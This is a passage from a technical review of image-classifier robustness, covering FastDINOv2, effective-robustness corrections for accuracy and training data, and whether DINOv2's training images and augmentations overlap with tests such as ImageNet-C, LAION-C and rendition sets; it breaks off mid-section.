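DINOv2's smaller encoders benefit from broad data and from distillation from a larger teacher, and the ablation above removes only the broad data. *FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline with neither, a ViT-B trained with the DINOv2 method on the 1.28 million ImageNet-1k photographs. A linear probe on the frozen encoder reached 77.8% accuracy on clean photographs, compared with 84.5% for the official ViT-B.

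Zhang and colleagues report a score of 56.5% for this baseline on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. They describe the measure as an average error rate over corruption types and severities, and don't mention dividing by AlexNet's error. The score therefore does not appear to be a mean corruption error (mCE), although it is close to the original DINO ViT-B's mCE of 56.6. They probably averaged over 19 corruptions, including the four extra ones, as they did in their smaller experiments.

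The next table shows the results on a common scale. Corrupted errors marked "about" use the same rough conversion from mCE as before.

| Network | Training images | Clean error | Corrupted error | Error added by corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-B, official, frozen | 142M, larger teacher | 15.5 | about 34 | 18 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B, retrained, frozen | ImageNet-1k | 22.2 | 56.5 | 34 |
| ConvNeXt-B, supervised | ImageNet-1k | 16.2 | about 37 | 21 |

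Without the broad data and the large teacher, corruption does almost twice as much damage as it does to the official encoder. Even if 56.5 were an mCE, corruption would add about 22 points, which is still more than it adds for the official encoder.

Trained on the same 1.28 million photographs, supervised ConvNeXt-B is also much more robust to corruption than the retrained DINOv2 encoder. The original DINO, which also learned from ImageNet-1k alone, has an mCE of 56.6, well above ConvNeXt-B's 46.8 (lower is better). Frozen self-supervised features therefore don't seem to have an advantage on ImageNet-C when all the models are trained only on ImageNet-1k. However, ConvNeXt-B differs from the self-supervised models in architecture as well as objective, and it had a more refined training recipe.

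The retrained encoder was also trained less than the official one. Zhang and colleagues used four GPUs and batches of 512 images. Their paper gives the length of the baseline run as 200 epochs in one place and 250 in another, so the encoder processed between 256 and 320 million images, counting repeats. The official ViT-B processed about 1.3 billion. The extra 16 points of damage are therefore the combined result of less data, no large teacher and shorter training, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

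The FastDINOv2 method trains on images shrunk to half their width for the first three quarters of the run, then on full-size images with a random square of noise added for the last quarter. The paper's published abstract reports that training time fell from 16.64 to 10.32 days with "matching robustness". On ImageNet-1k, the corrupted error is almost unchanged at 56.7%, but clean accuracy falls by 1.6 points.

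In a smaller experiment with 100 classes, the same method raised accuracy on corrupted images from 46.8% to 52.9%. Nearly all of the gain came from the four kinds of noise, where accuracy rose by 21 to 28 points. On the other 15 corruptions, it rose by about 1 point on average. Since the training images contained patches of Gaussian noise, the gain is mostly robustness to a distortion already present in training. The paper also describes training the probe on the clean validation photographs whose distorted copies make up the test. If that description is accurate, all the corrupted scores in the smaller experiment are too high.

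## Statistical corrections for accuracy and training data

Classifiers that are better at recognising ordinary photographs are usually also better with sketches and unusual viewpoints. A higher score on shifted images can therefore come from better recognition in general, and many of the networks compared so far differ by a point or more in clean accuracy. Effective robustness corrects for this by measuring how far a classifier's accuracy under a shift exceeds the accuracy expected from its clean score. The correction is harder to interpret when the classifiers learned from different images, as DINOv2 and an ImageNet-trained network did.

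### How effective robustness works

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two hypothetical classifiers. Classifier A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while classifier B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

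To separate accuracy from robustness, they fit a line to a set of reference networks, which learned from ImageNet without any special technique for robustness. The line predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy $x$ on the standard set:

$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}\big(w\,\text{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here expit is the inverse of logit, and the fit determines $w$ and $b$. The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 80% to 90%, which halves the errors, counts twice as much as going from 50% to 60%. The effective robustness of a classifier $f$ is its distance above the line:

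$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

A classifier on the trend line has an effective robustness of zero, however much accuracy it loses. For example, a network whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68.6% is on the ImageNet-V2 trend line described earlier, so its effective robustness is zero.

In their 2022 experiments with refitted linear heads, Shi and colleagues use "effective robustness" in a second sense, to mean the plain drop in accuracy, so lower is better. The same network would score 11.4 by their definition and 0 by the original one.

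A high $\rho$ doesn't make a classifier worth using, because a change in training can raise $\rho$ while lowering accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy from adding a technique to a given network. On one test that uses neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5, so ordinary networks were still the better choice for those frames.

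### Which networks rise above the line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Using 78 standard networks, they fitted a line that predicts accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNet-V2 ($r^2$ = 1.00) and very good for ObjectNet (0.95). Most techniques meant to improve robustness left networks close to the line on these natural shifts.

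The main exceptions were networks trained on much more data, and their gains on ImageNet-V2 were small. Effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 for several trained on a billion Instagram images, and 1.1 for one trained on 300 million images from Google's JFT collection. Another network trained on the same 300 million images scored −0.23, so a large dataset didn't guarantee a gain. Networks trained on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet were less accurate but stayed on the line.

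Effective robustness was much larger under changes of style. On ImageNet-R, it reached 29.1 points with extra data, 22.7 for an adversarially trained network without extra data, and 11.2 with two kinds of data augmentation. A frozen encoder's positive effective robustness on ImageNet-R is therefore not unusual in itself.

Robustness to synthetic corruption poorly predicted robustness on new photographs. Across the non-standard networks, effective robustness to corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The correlation is low partly because nearly every network is close to the ImageNet-V2 line, leaving little variation to predict, but Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions for the other natural shifts. Brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most corruptions, but training on them produced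 little robustness to new datasets. DINOv3's low mean corruption error (mCE) is therefore weak evidence about how it would handle photographs from a new source.

ImageNet-A behaves differently because it consists of images that ResNet-50 got wrong. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so a small difference in clean accuracy can look like a large difference in robustness.

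### Correcting for the training data

CLIP seemed to be a clear exception to the trend because, without any ImageNet training, it scored far above the line on several shifts. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023; a different group from Shi and colleagues, 2022) argue that much of this surplus comes from using ImageNet as the only standard test set. A CLIP model trained on web images is at a disadvantage on ImageNet, so its ImageNet accuracy understates its general ability and the line predicts too low an accuracy for it on shifted data.

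One study tested how the choice of standard test set affects measured robustness. It compared ImageNet-trained networks with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs, and used ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test set. The order reversed when held-out YFCC images were used instead, so each group looked more robust when the standard test set came from the other group's training data.

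Their correction uses a standard test set for each source of training data. With accuracy $x$ on one and $y$ on the other, the prediction becomes a plane on the logit scale instead of a line:

$$\beta(x,y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

Effective robustness is again the actual shifted accuracy minus the prediction.

To see how much this can change, suppose a web-trained classifier scores 70% on ImageNet, 80% on held-out web images and 62% on sketches.

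- With ImageNet alone, let $w = 1$ and $b = -0.85$. Since logit(0.70) is 0.85, the line predicts expit(0), or 50%. The classifier has an advantage of 12 points.
- With both sets, let $w_x = w_y = 0.5$ and $b = -0.71$. Since logit(0.80) is 1.39, the sum is 0.42 + 0.69 − 0.71 = 0.40, and the plane predicts 60%. The advantage is now 2 points.

Both formulas predict 50% for an ImageNet-trained classifier that scores 70% on ImageNet and 64% on web images. The correction changes the prediction only for the classifier that is unusually good on web images.

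The researchers fitted real planes using networks they trained on ImageNet, on captioned web images and on mixtures of the two. They varied the amount of data to get a wide range of accuracies. They made the web test sets automatically by matching captions or tags to ImageNet class names. The table shows effective robustness in points for CLIP models trained on LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images. The researchers trained 14 of these models on up to 15 million images and included them in the fit. They left out the OpenCLIP models, which they downloaded already trained on 400 million LAION images.

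| Shifted test set | 14 CLIP models, ImageNet only | 14 CLIP models, both standards | OpenCLIP, ImageNet only | OpenCLIP, both standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 | 38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 | −1.4 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 1.3 |

CLIP's average advantage almost disappears. The plane also fits much better than the line, with $R^2$ on ImageNet-R rising from 0.216 to 0.982 for the networks in the LAION comparison. The OpenCLIP results are stronger evidence, because a regression tends to leave residuals close to zero for the networks it was fitted to. OpenCLIP still has a surplus of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

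The study compares CLIP models with SLIP models, which combine CLIP's training with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. On YFCC data and with both standards, SLIP models had an average effective robustness of 3.2 points, compared with −1.3 for CLIP models from the same developers. Shi, Carlini and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, because SimCLR's altered images may change the training distribution that the correction is supposed to cover. The gain also varied between SLIP models. The result is still a reason to test self-supervised encoders in this way.

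### Does the correction remove a real benefit?

Broad training data may be the reason a classifier is robust. If web images teach an encoder to recognise drawings, they could raise its accuracy on both held-out web images and ImageNet-R. Holding web accuracy constant would then remove part of the training data's benefit from the comparison.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) uses ImageNet as its only standard. It studies shifts away from ImageNet and describes most zero-shot CLIP models as "without doubt significantly more robust" to these shifts than fine-tuned or supervised ones. But it reports that CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs with captions had no effective robustness, just like supervised networks trained on ImageNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) likewise attributes CLIP's gains to the distribution of its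 training images. Both papers and the 2023 correction agree that the data matters more than the captions, but they differ on whether a gain from data should count as robustness.

Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Someone picking a classifier for sketches wants the one that does best on sketches, even if its advantage comes from web images, so the ImageNet-only measure or even raw accuracy is appropriate. Someone studying whether self-supervised learning itself makes features more robust needs to remove the effect of the data, so the measure with several standards is closer to the right comparison. Neither measure distinguishes an encoder that generalises to sketches from one that was pretrained on many of them.

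### Failures that pretraining can and cannot repair

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, used effective robustness to test when pretraining helps. They fitted a line to 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared 55 pretrained networks, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with that line. Some of the pretrained networks were far above the line on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, their highest effective robustness was 1.80 points, although the largest network had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs.

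Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference by separating two causes of failure. A classifier may meet something absent from its labelled training images, such as a night scene after training only on daytime photographs. Or the labelled images may be biased, as when most cows stand on grass, so that the classifier fails when more cows appear elsewhere, even though the shifted images contain nothing new. They argue that pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but not with biased labelled data.

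They prove a version of this for logistic regression. Each input is a vector $x$, and training adjusts a weight vector $w$, starting from $w_{\text{init}}$, which comes from pretraining. Suppose one number in $x$ measures darkness and is zero in every training image. Gradient descent changes $w$ only by adding multiples of the training vectors, so the weight on darkness never changes. More generally, if the training vectors occupy only a subspace $W$, the final weights are

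$$\hat{w} = w^*_{W} + \text{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}}$$

The labelled data alone determines $w^*_{W}$, the part of the classifier's weights inside the subspace. Pretraining affects only the remaining part, which matters only for inputs with a component outside the subspace. On inputs that lie inside it, the trained classifier makes the same predictions whatever its starting point.

Deep networks showed the same pattern when the researchers altered ImageNet. Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness when a colour tint matched the class in training but not in the test, or when common and rare classes swapped frequencies. It helped substantially when the test images had a tint absent from training or were upside down.

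For real shifts, a classifier was trained to identify which images could plausibly have come from ImageNet. On sketches and renditions, pretraining helped much more with the images that looked unlike ImageNet. But only 162 images in ImageNet-Sketch looked like ImageNet photographs, too few for a precise result. On ImageNet-V2, pretraining helped little with either group, perhaps because the new photographs are harder than ImageNet's but not very different from them.

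Biased labels need a different remedy, which is to train on balanced data. On satellite images, combining pretraining with a final layer retrained on balanced data gave greater effective robustness than either did alone. Another test involved telling blond from non-blond hair in photographs where few of the men were blond. Fine-tuning a pretrained network on 64 carefully balanced images made it more robust than fine-tuning it on the whole biased dataset.

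These results come from fine-tuning all layers of a network, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that training only the final layer often preserves more robustness. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to linear probes, because pretraining gives a probe its fixed features but not its initial weights. The argument is still consistent with the earlier experiment with digits and photographs, in which self-supervised features contained the right information but a probe trained on biased labels didn't use it.

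The usual benchmarks may also contain too few harmful biases to test this kind of failure. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a strong positive trend between clean and shifted accuracy is a sign of this problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find that the trend holds for popular benchmarks as a whole but not for some groups of related images within them. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the trend. A frozen encoder whose accuracy on sketches is well above the trend line could still fail on a task with harmful biases.

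### Applying the corrections to DINOv2

No published study seems to have applied either regression to DINOv2 or DINOv3, and the robustness tables in both papers give uncorrected scores. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which predates DINOv2, added self-supervised networks and CLIP to the 2020 testbed. It singles out two CLIP models as clearly above the line on every natural shift from ImageNet.

The ImageNet-only version is easy to approximate from published scores. A line through the logit-transformed scores of two reference networks trained on ImageNet-1k, ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-B, gives a prediction for a classifier with the same 84.5% clean accuracy as DINOv2's ViT-B.

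| Test set | ConvNeXt-B | Predicted at 84.5% clean accuracy | DINOv2 ViT-B | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 51.3 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 10.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.2 | 40.2 | 50.6 | 10.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 36.7 | 42.9 | 55.1 | 12.2 |

DINOv2's lead over ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-A shrinks from 18 points to 12, while most of its lead on the other two sets remains. Two networks from one family are far too few to fit a reliable line, so these figures are only a rough guide. They also don't show whether the remaining lead comes from DINOv2's method or its data.

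The surplus on ImageNet-V2 is probably much smaller. DINOv3's 7B model scores 88.4% on ImageNet and 81.4% on ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues' linear fit predicts 77.9% on ImageNet-V2, which would give a surplus of 3.5 points, but this extrapolates beyond the accuracy of any network they used. Redrawing the trend on the logit scale raises the prediction to about 80% and cuts the surplus to 1–2 points, similar to the maximum that Cohen-Wang and colleagues found.

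With matched training data, neither captions nor self-supervision raises probe accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a mild shift, noticeably above the linear trend for ImageNet-trained networks. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images and report accuracies of 53.0% for CLIP and 53.5% for DINO. The trend predicts 52.8% and 53.5%.

The large effective robustness of zero-shot CLIP is a poor guide to what a DINOv2 probe should achieve, because the standard DINOv2 tests all use a probe fully trained on ImageNet. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, fitting a linear classifier on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4% but removed almost all of CLIP's effective robustness.

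Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, come closest to a corrected test of DINOv2. They evaluated 326 networks and divided accuracy on shifted images by clean accuracy. Self-supervised encoders with linear probes, including DINOv2, were generally worse than supervised networks with matching architectures, including in clean accuracy. They did better on changes of style, but not on corruption. These results are averages over several self-supervised methods, so they don't show how DINOv2 did alone.

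Dividing by clean accuracy doesn't fully remove its effect. On the ImageNet-V2 trend line, a network with 60% clean accuracy keeps 77% of that accuracy, while one with 80% keeps 86%. The ratio therefore favours more accurate networks. This may understate the probes' advantage on changes of style and exaggerate their weakness on corruption.

*Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) plots clean accuracy against shifted accuracy for small modules added to DINOv2. The plots compare these modules with each other and include no line for supervised networks.

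The version with several standards is much harder to apply. It requires labelled test images from the same distribution as DINOv2's 142 million training images, which Meta has not released. Fan and colleagues list the datasets in the collection, and an analyst could hold out images from the public ones, such as ImageNet-21k, but not from the web images that Meta selected. The regression would also need many networks trained on each kind of data and on mixtures. Shi, Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly apply to models with private training data.

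When a model is distilled, it is unclear whether to count its teacher's training data as well as its own. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) describes Proteus, a method for distilling DINOv2 using only ImageNet-1k images. The Proteus ViT-L and the official DINOv2 ViT-L have the same teacher and almost the same clean accuracy, so comparing them requires no correction for accuracy.

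| ViT-L distilled from DINOv2 ViT-g | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, 142M images | 86.3 | 59.4 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 31.4 |
| Proteus, ImageNet-1k images | 86.2 | 59.8 | 73.9 | 68.7 | 29.9 |

Proteus is nearly as robust as the official model on most of these tests, and slightly more robust to corruption. It has a large surplus when compared with ImageNet, which is the right standard if only the student's images count as training data. If the teacher's images count too, the analysis again depends on Meta's unreleased collection. Whether to count the teacher's images is also a question for all of DINOv2's smaller models.

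A different predictor could avoid the need for training data. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) uses a tree of word meanings to measure how serious a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet are. Mistaking a cat for a dog counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for a car. Across 36 networks trained on ImageNet labels and 39 trained with text, this measure predicted accuracy on shifted images well for both groups, while ImageNet accuracy did not. Anyone could calculate it for a DINOv2 probe, but it would only predict the probe's accuracy on shifted images and wouldn't separate the effect of self-supervised learning from that of the training data.

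Web-DINO is a more practical candidate for the full correction. Its images come from public web crawls and have captions, so researchers could label a test set automatically. The published 7B versions trained on two, four and eight billion images are too close in ImageNet accuracy (86.0% to 86.5%) for a fit. Researchers would need to train weaker versions on less data, and also train supervised networks and encoders on mixtures of ImageNet and web images.

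## Whether the test images are new to the model

A set of sketches tests generalisation only if the encoder hasn't already learned from sketches. An encoder can have prior exposure to a test in three ways:

- Its pretraining data can include copies of the test images.
- Its pretraining data can include other images with the same style or degradation, such as different sketches or blurred photographs.
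- Its training program can alter images in ways that resemble the test corruptions.

Copies of test images in the training data probably have little effect on DINOv2's results. Some of the augmentations used to train it overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but the overlap is unlikely to explain all of its lead over OpenCLIP. The effect of having seen similar styles in training is unknown, because the best evidence comes from models trained with captions, and DINOv2 was trained without them.

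### How Meta assembled DINOv2's training images

Oquab and colleagues started with images from a public web crawl and kept those that resembled images in established datasets. They compared images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. The procedure had five steps:

1. Collect about 1.3 billion images from the crawl, leaving out unsafe content and blurring identifiable faces.
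2. Group near-duplicates, using features from a copy-detection network and a similarity threshold of 0.6. Keep one image per group, which leaves 1.1 billion.
3. Compare the remaining images with the training and test images of the benchmarks, using a stricter threshold of 0.45. Discard every web image in a group that contains a benchmark image, which leaves 744 million.
4. For each image in a large curated dataset, retrieve the most similar web images. The researchers took four for each image in ImageNet-22k and Google Landmarks, and 32 for each ImageNet-1k training image. The features for this step came from a self-supervised encoder trained on ImageNet-22k.
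5. For the smaller datasets, sort the web images into 100,000 clusters. Take 10,000 images from every cluster that matches more than three images in the dataset, up to a limit of one million per dataset.

| Part of DINOv2's training data | Images (millions) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k itself | 14.2 |
| Web images similar to ImageNet-22k | 56.8 |
| Web images similar to ImageNet-1k | 41.0 |
| Google Landmarks and similar web images | 7.9 |
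| Mapillary street scenes | 1.4 |
| Web images matched to smaller datasets | 20.8 |
| Total | 142.1 |

ImageNet and similar images therefore make up 79% of the training data. This gives DINOv2 extensive exposure to ImageNet's classes, and the earlier data ablation showed that such exposure improves results on ImageNet-A.

Filtering the web crawl against benchmark images removed about 356 million images, nearly a third of those left at that stage. The benchmarks contain far fewer images, so the filter probably removed many that were only similar to benchmark images. But it covered only the web crawl. The training data also included all of ImageNet-22k, and the DINOv2 paper describes no search for test images within it. The paper doesn't list ObjectNet among its benchmarks either, so the filter may not have covered it. Copies of ObjectNet's photographs are unlikely to appear in an ordinary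 web crawl, though, because crowd workers took them for that dataset.

Even if some copies remained, they might not raise the scores much, because the encoder would have seen them without labels. *EVA-02* (2023) includes a test of this for an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images. One version was trained on 38 million images, including all the test images of Objects365, an object-detection dataset, and another was trained on ImageNet-21k. After both were trained to detect objects, the contamination had little effect on the final scores. This is indirect evidence about DINOv2, which has a different training objective and normally stays frozen.

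Deduplication doesn't make a style unfamiliar, because it can remove copies of one sketch of a terrier but leave a thousand other sketches of terriers. Oquab and colleagues didn't use ImageNet-A, -C, -R or -Sketch to retrieve training images, but they did use images from the Metropolitan Museum's art collection. These matched about 6,300 of the 100,000 clusters, from which they kept a million web images. They also retrieved 830,000 images using the old photographs in AmsterTime, a dataset that pairs historical and modern views of Amsterdam. They don't report how many of the retrieved images are paintings, drawings or degraded photographs.

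### Training alterations that resemble the test

DINOv2's training code crops and flips photographs, changes their colours, turns some crops grey, blurs some and solarises others (inverts their bright pixels). Because the student network is trained to match the teacher despite these differences, the loss directly rewards features that stay the same under blur and colour changes.

Brightness and contrast are among the properties that the colour changes vary, and they are also two of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Other alterations overlap with the test less obviously. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how closely a training alteration resembles a test corruption. They represented each alteration $t$ by the average change it makes to an image's features:

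$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat{f}(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, taken from a network trained without special alterations. They then measured the distance from the average effect of a corruption $c$ to the nearest of many sampled training alterations $a$:

$$d = \min_{a} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\|$$

The formula uses the nearest alteration because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, a network did well on impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) even when only a tiny share of its training images contained it.

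Mintun and colleagues trained networks on 512 combinations of simple image alterations and tested them on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. A smaller distance between the training alterations and a corruption generally went with a lower error on that corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Solarising was close to impulse noise because both create bright pixels. AutoAugment, a training recipe that includes Gaussian blur and contrast changes, was close to the defocus blur and contrast corruptions.

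They then built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted its severity so that the two sets were about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table shows error rates for ResNet-50 trained with several recipes.

| Training recipe | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C̄ error | Gain over ordinary training, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C̄ |
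|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (squares of noise) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (mixtures of simple alterations) | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every recipe helped less on the unfamiliar corruptions, and Patch Gaussian lost nearly all its benefit. Five networks that didn't rely mainly on altered images did not show this pattern, and three of them did better on ImageNet-C̄ than on ImageNet-C.

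By these results, DINOv2's training includes close matches for at least four ImageNet-C corruptions: brightness, contrast, defocus blur and impulse noise. The largest DINOv2 model has an mCE 17.1 points lower than OpenCLIP's, and these matches could explain part of that gap because CLIP-style training normally uses random crops and few other alterations. If DINOv2's alterations removed all the damage from those four corruptions, its error under each would equal its clean error of 13.5%. DINOv2's score for each would then be about 17, using AlexNet's average corrupted error, compared with OpenCLIP's average of 45. By this rough calculation, averaged over all 15 corruptions, the four would account for about 7.5 of the 17.1 points. If the alterations also removed all the damage from the other three kinds of blur, the total would be about 13 points.

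So even a generous estimate leaves part of the lead unexplained. The calculation assumes that OpenCLIP does equally badly under every corruption, so separate errors for each corruption would allow a better estimate. Testing DINOv2 on ImageNet-C̄ would be even more informative.

Supervised networks need the same check. DeiT3, the supervised network that slightly beat DINO in the CNS-Bench comparison, was trained with a recipe that turns each image greyscale, solarises it or blurs it, and can also change its colours. DINOv2's training uses nearly the same changes, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour either side. The ResNet-50 trained with PRIME and DeepAugment is a less certain baseline, because DeepAugment's own gain shrank by two fifths on ImageNet-C̄.

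### LAION-C and distortions that are rare on the web

Even without such alterations, an encoder can learn about blur and noise from ordinary web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. They then designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of a photograph with another picture of similar average colour.
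- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and moves its colour channels out of line.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid.

Each distortion comes in five strengths. The benchmark has 131,040 images, made from ImageNet validation photographs and sorted into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair.

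To check that these distortions were less familiar, Li and colleagues compared the average and spread of each dataset's CLIP features with those of LAION. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports their argument about models trained on LAION, but they didn't measure the distance to DINOv2's training data.

The LAION-C paper also cites the benchmark's greater difficulty as evidence that it is unfamiliar to models. That evidence is weaker because some distortions hide the object. At full strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object and geometric shapes about 93%.

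The researchers tested 58 models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. Some of the results are below.

| Classifier | Clean ImageNet accuracy | LAION-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02 large | 90.1 | 66.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L, fine-tuned | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| Best human observer | – | 55.2 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21k labels | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| Average human observer | – | 47.0 |
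| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP pretraining, fine-tuned | 87.6 | 42.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 19.9 |

The best model beat the best person by 12.3 points overall, mainly on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. The best person was ahead on mosaic and very slightly ahead on glitched images. Li and colleagues suspect that models use bits of the background that people ignore, so outscoring people doesn't mean that a model recognises objects the way people do.

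For 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two benchmarks was 0.66, so about five in six pairs of models came in the same order on both. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore useful evidence about unfamiliar distortions, but it isn't enough to rank two models with similar scores.

An experiment by Li and colleagues also shows how much exposure can raise a score. After they fine-tuned a large CLIP model on 336,000 labelled training images with the same six distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 87.7%. (These averages come from the main table; an appendix table gives different results for stickers and geometric shapes.) Exposure without labels can also help, as in the Self-Soupervision experiments, where the gain on LAION-C was 7 points.

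The main results include no frozen DINO model, and nobody seems to have published a LAION-C score for one since. The two EVA models are not a substitute, because they were pretrained to predict a CLIP model's features from partly hidden images and later fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. The most useful comparison in the table for DINOv2's ViT-B is the supervised ViT-B, which has the same basic architecture and scores 47.1%. An existing DINOv2 probe could be tested without new training by averaging its ImageNet class probabilities within each of the 16 broad classes.

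DINOv2's lead over OpenCLIP on ImageNet-C is unlikely to come mainly from familiarity with degraded web images. OpenCLIP has a much worse mCE even though it was trained on far more web images, taken from LAION, where Li and colleagues found the corruptions.

### CLIP without drawings

Exposure seems to matter more for drawings and paintings. Earlier work removed near-copies of test images from CLIP's training data and found that the model still generalised well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, the paper's term for drawings, paintings and other images with simplified textures.

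To remove the whole style, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the unlabelled images. They set the threshold so that 98% of the images accepted for a category belonged there. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, because at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R and several others belonged to the opposite category.

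They then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models from scratch on datasets of equal size. The scores are average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| 57 million training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The natural-only dataset also leaves out ambiguous images, which could have contributed to the fall, but adding clear renditions was enough to restore the score (last row). Across training sets of 4 to 57 million images, the natural-only models were about 0.4 times as accurate as ordinary CLIP models on most of the cleaned rendition sets.

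CLIP did learn something useful for drawings from photographs alone, since 17.8% is well above chance. Models trained on a larger number of natural images also needed fewer training renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A small share of drawings in a very large collection of photographs could therefore have a large effect.

### What the CLIP results mean for DINOv2

Removing near-copies of test images from the training data doesn't remove other images in the same style. This applies directly to DINOv2 because it concerns the data, not the training method. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't train a DINO model, so it is a conjecture that DINOv2 would also lose half its accuracy on drawings. They expect their findings to hold for other training methods because earlier experiments found similar effective robustness in CLIP, supervised and SimCLR-based models trained on the same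 data.

DINOv2 probably saw a smaller share of drawings than CLIP did. By classifier estimates, renditions make up 7.9% to 13.9% of LAION but only 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet-1k's training set. If the ImageNet part of DINOv2's data had the same share of renditions as ImageNet-1k, and the museum clusters added up to a million more, the total would be between about 0.4 and 2.3 million, or at most 1.6% of the training images. This is only a guess, because ImageNet-22k may contain more drawings and retrieval may favour some styles.

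The published scores give mixed evidence about the effect of exposure on DINO encoders:

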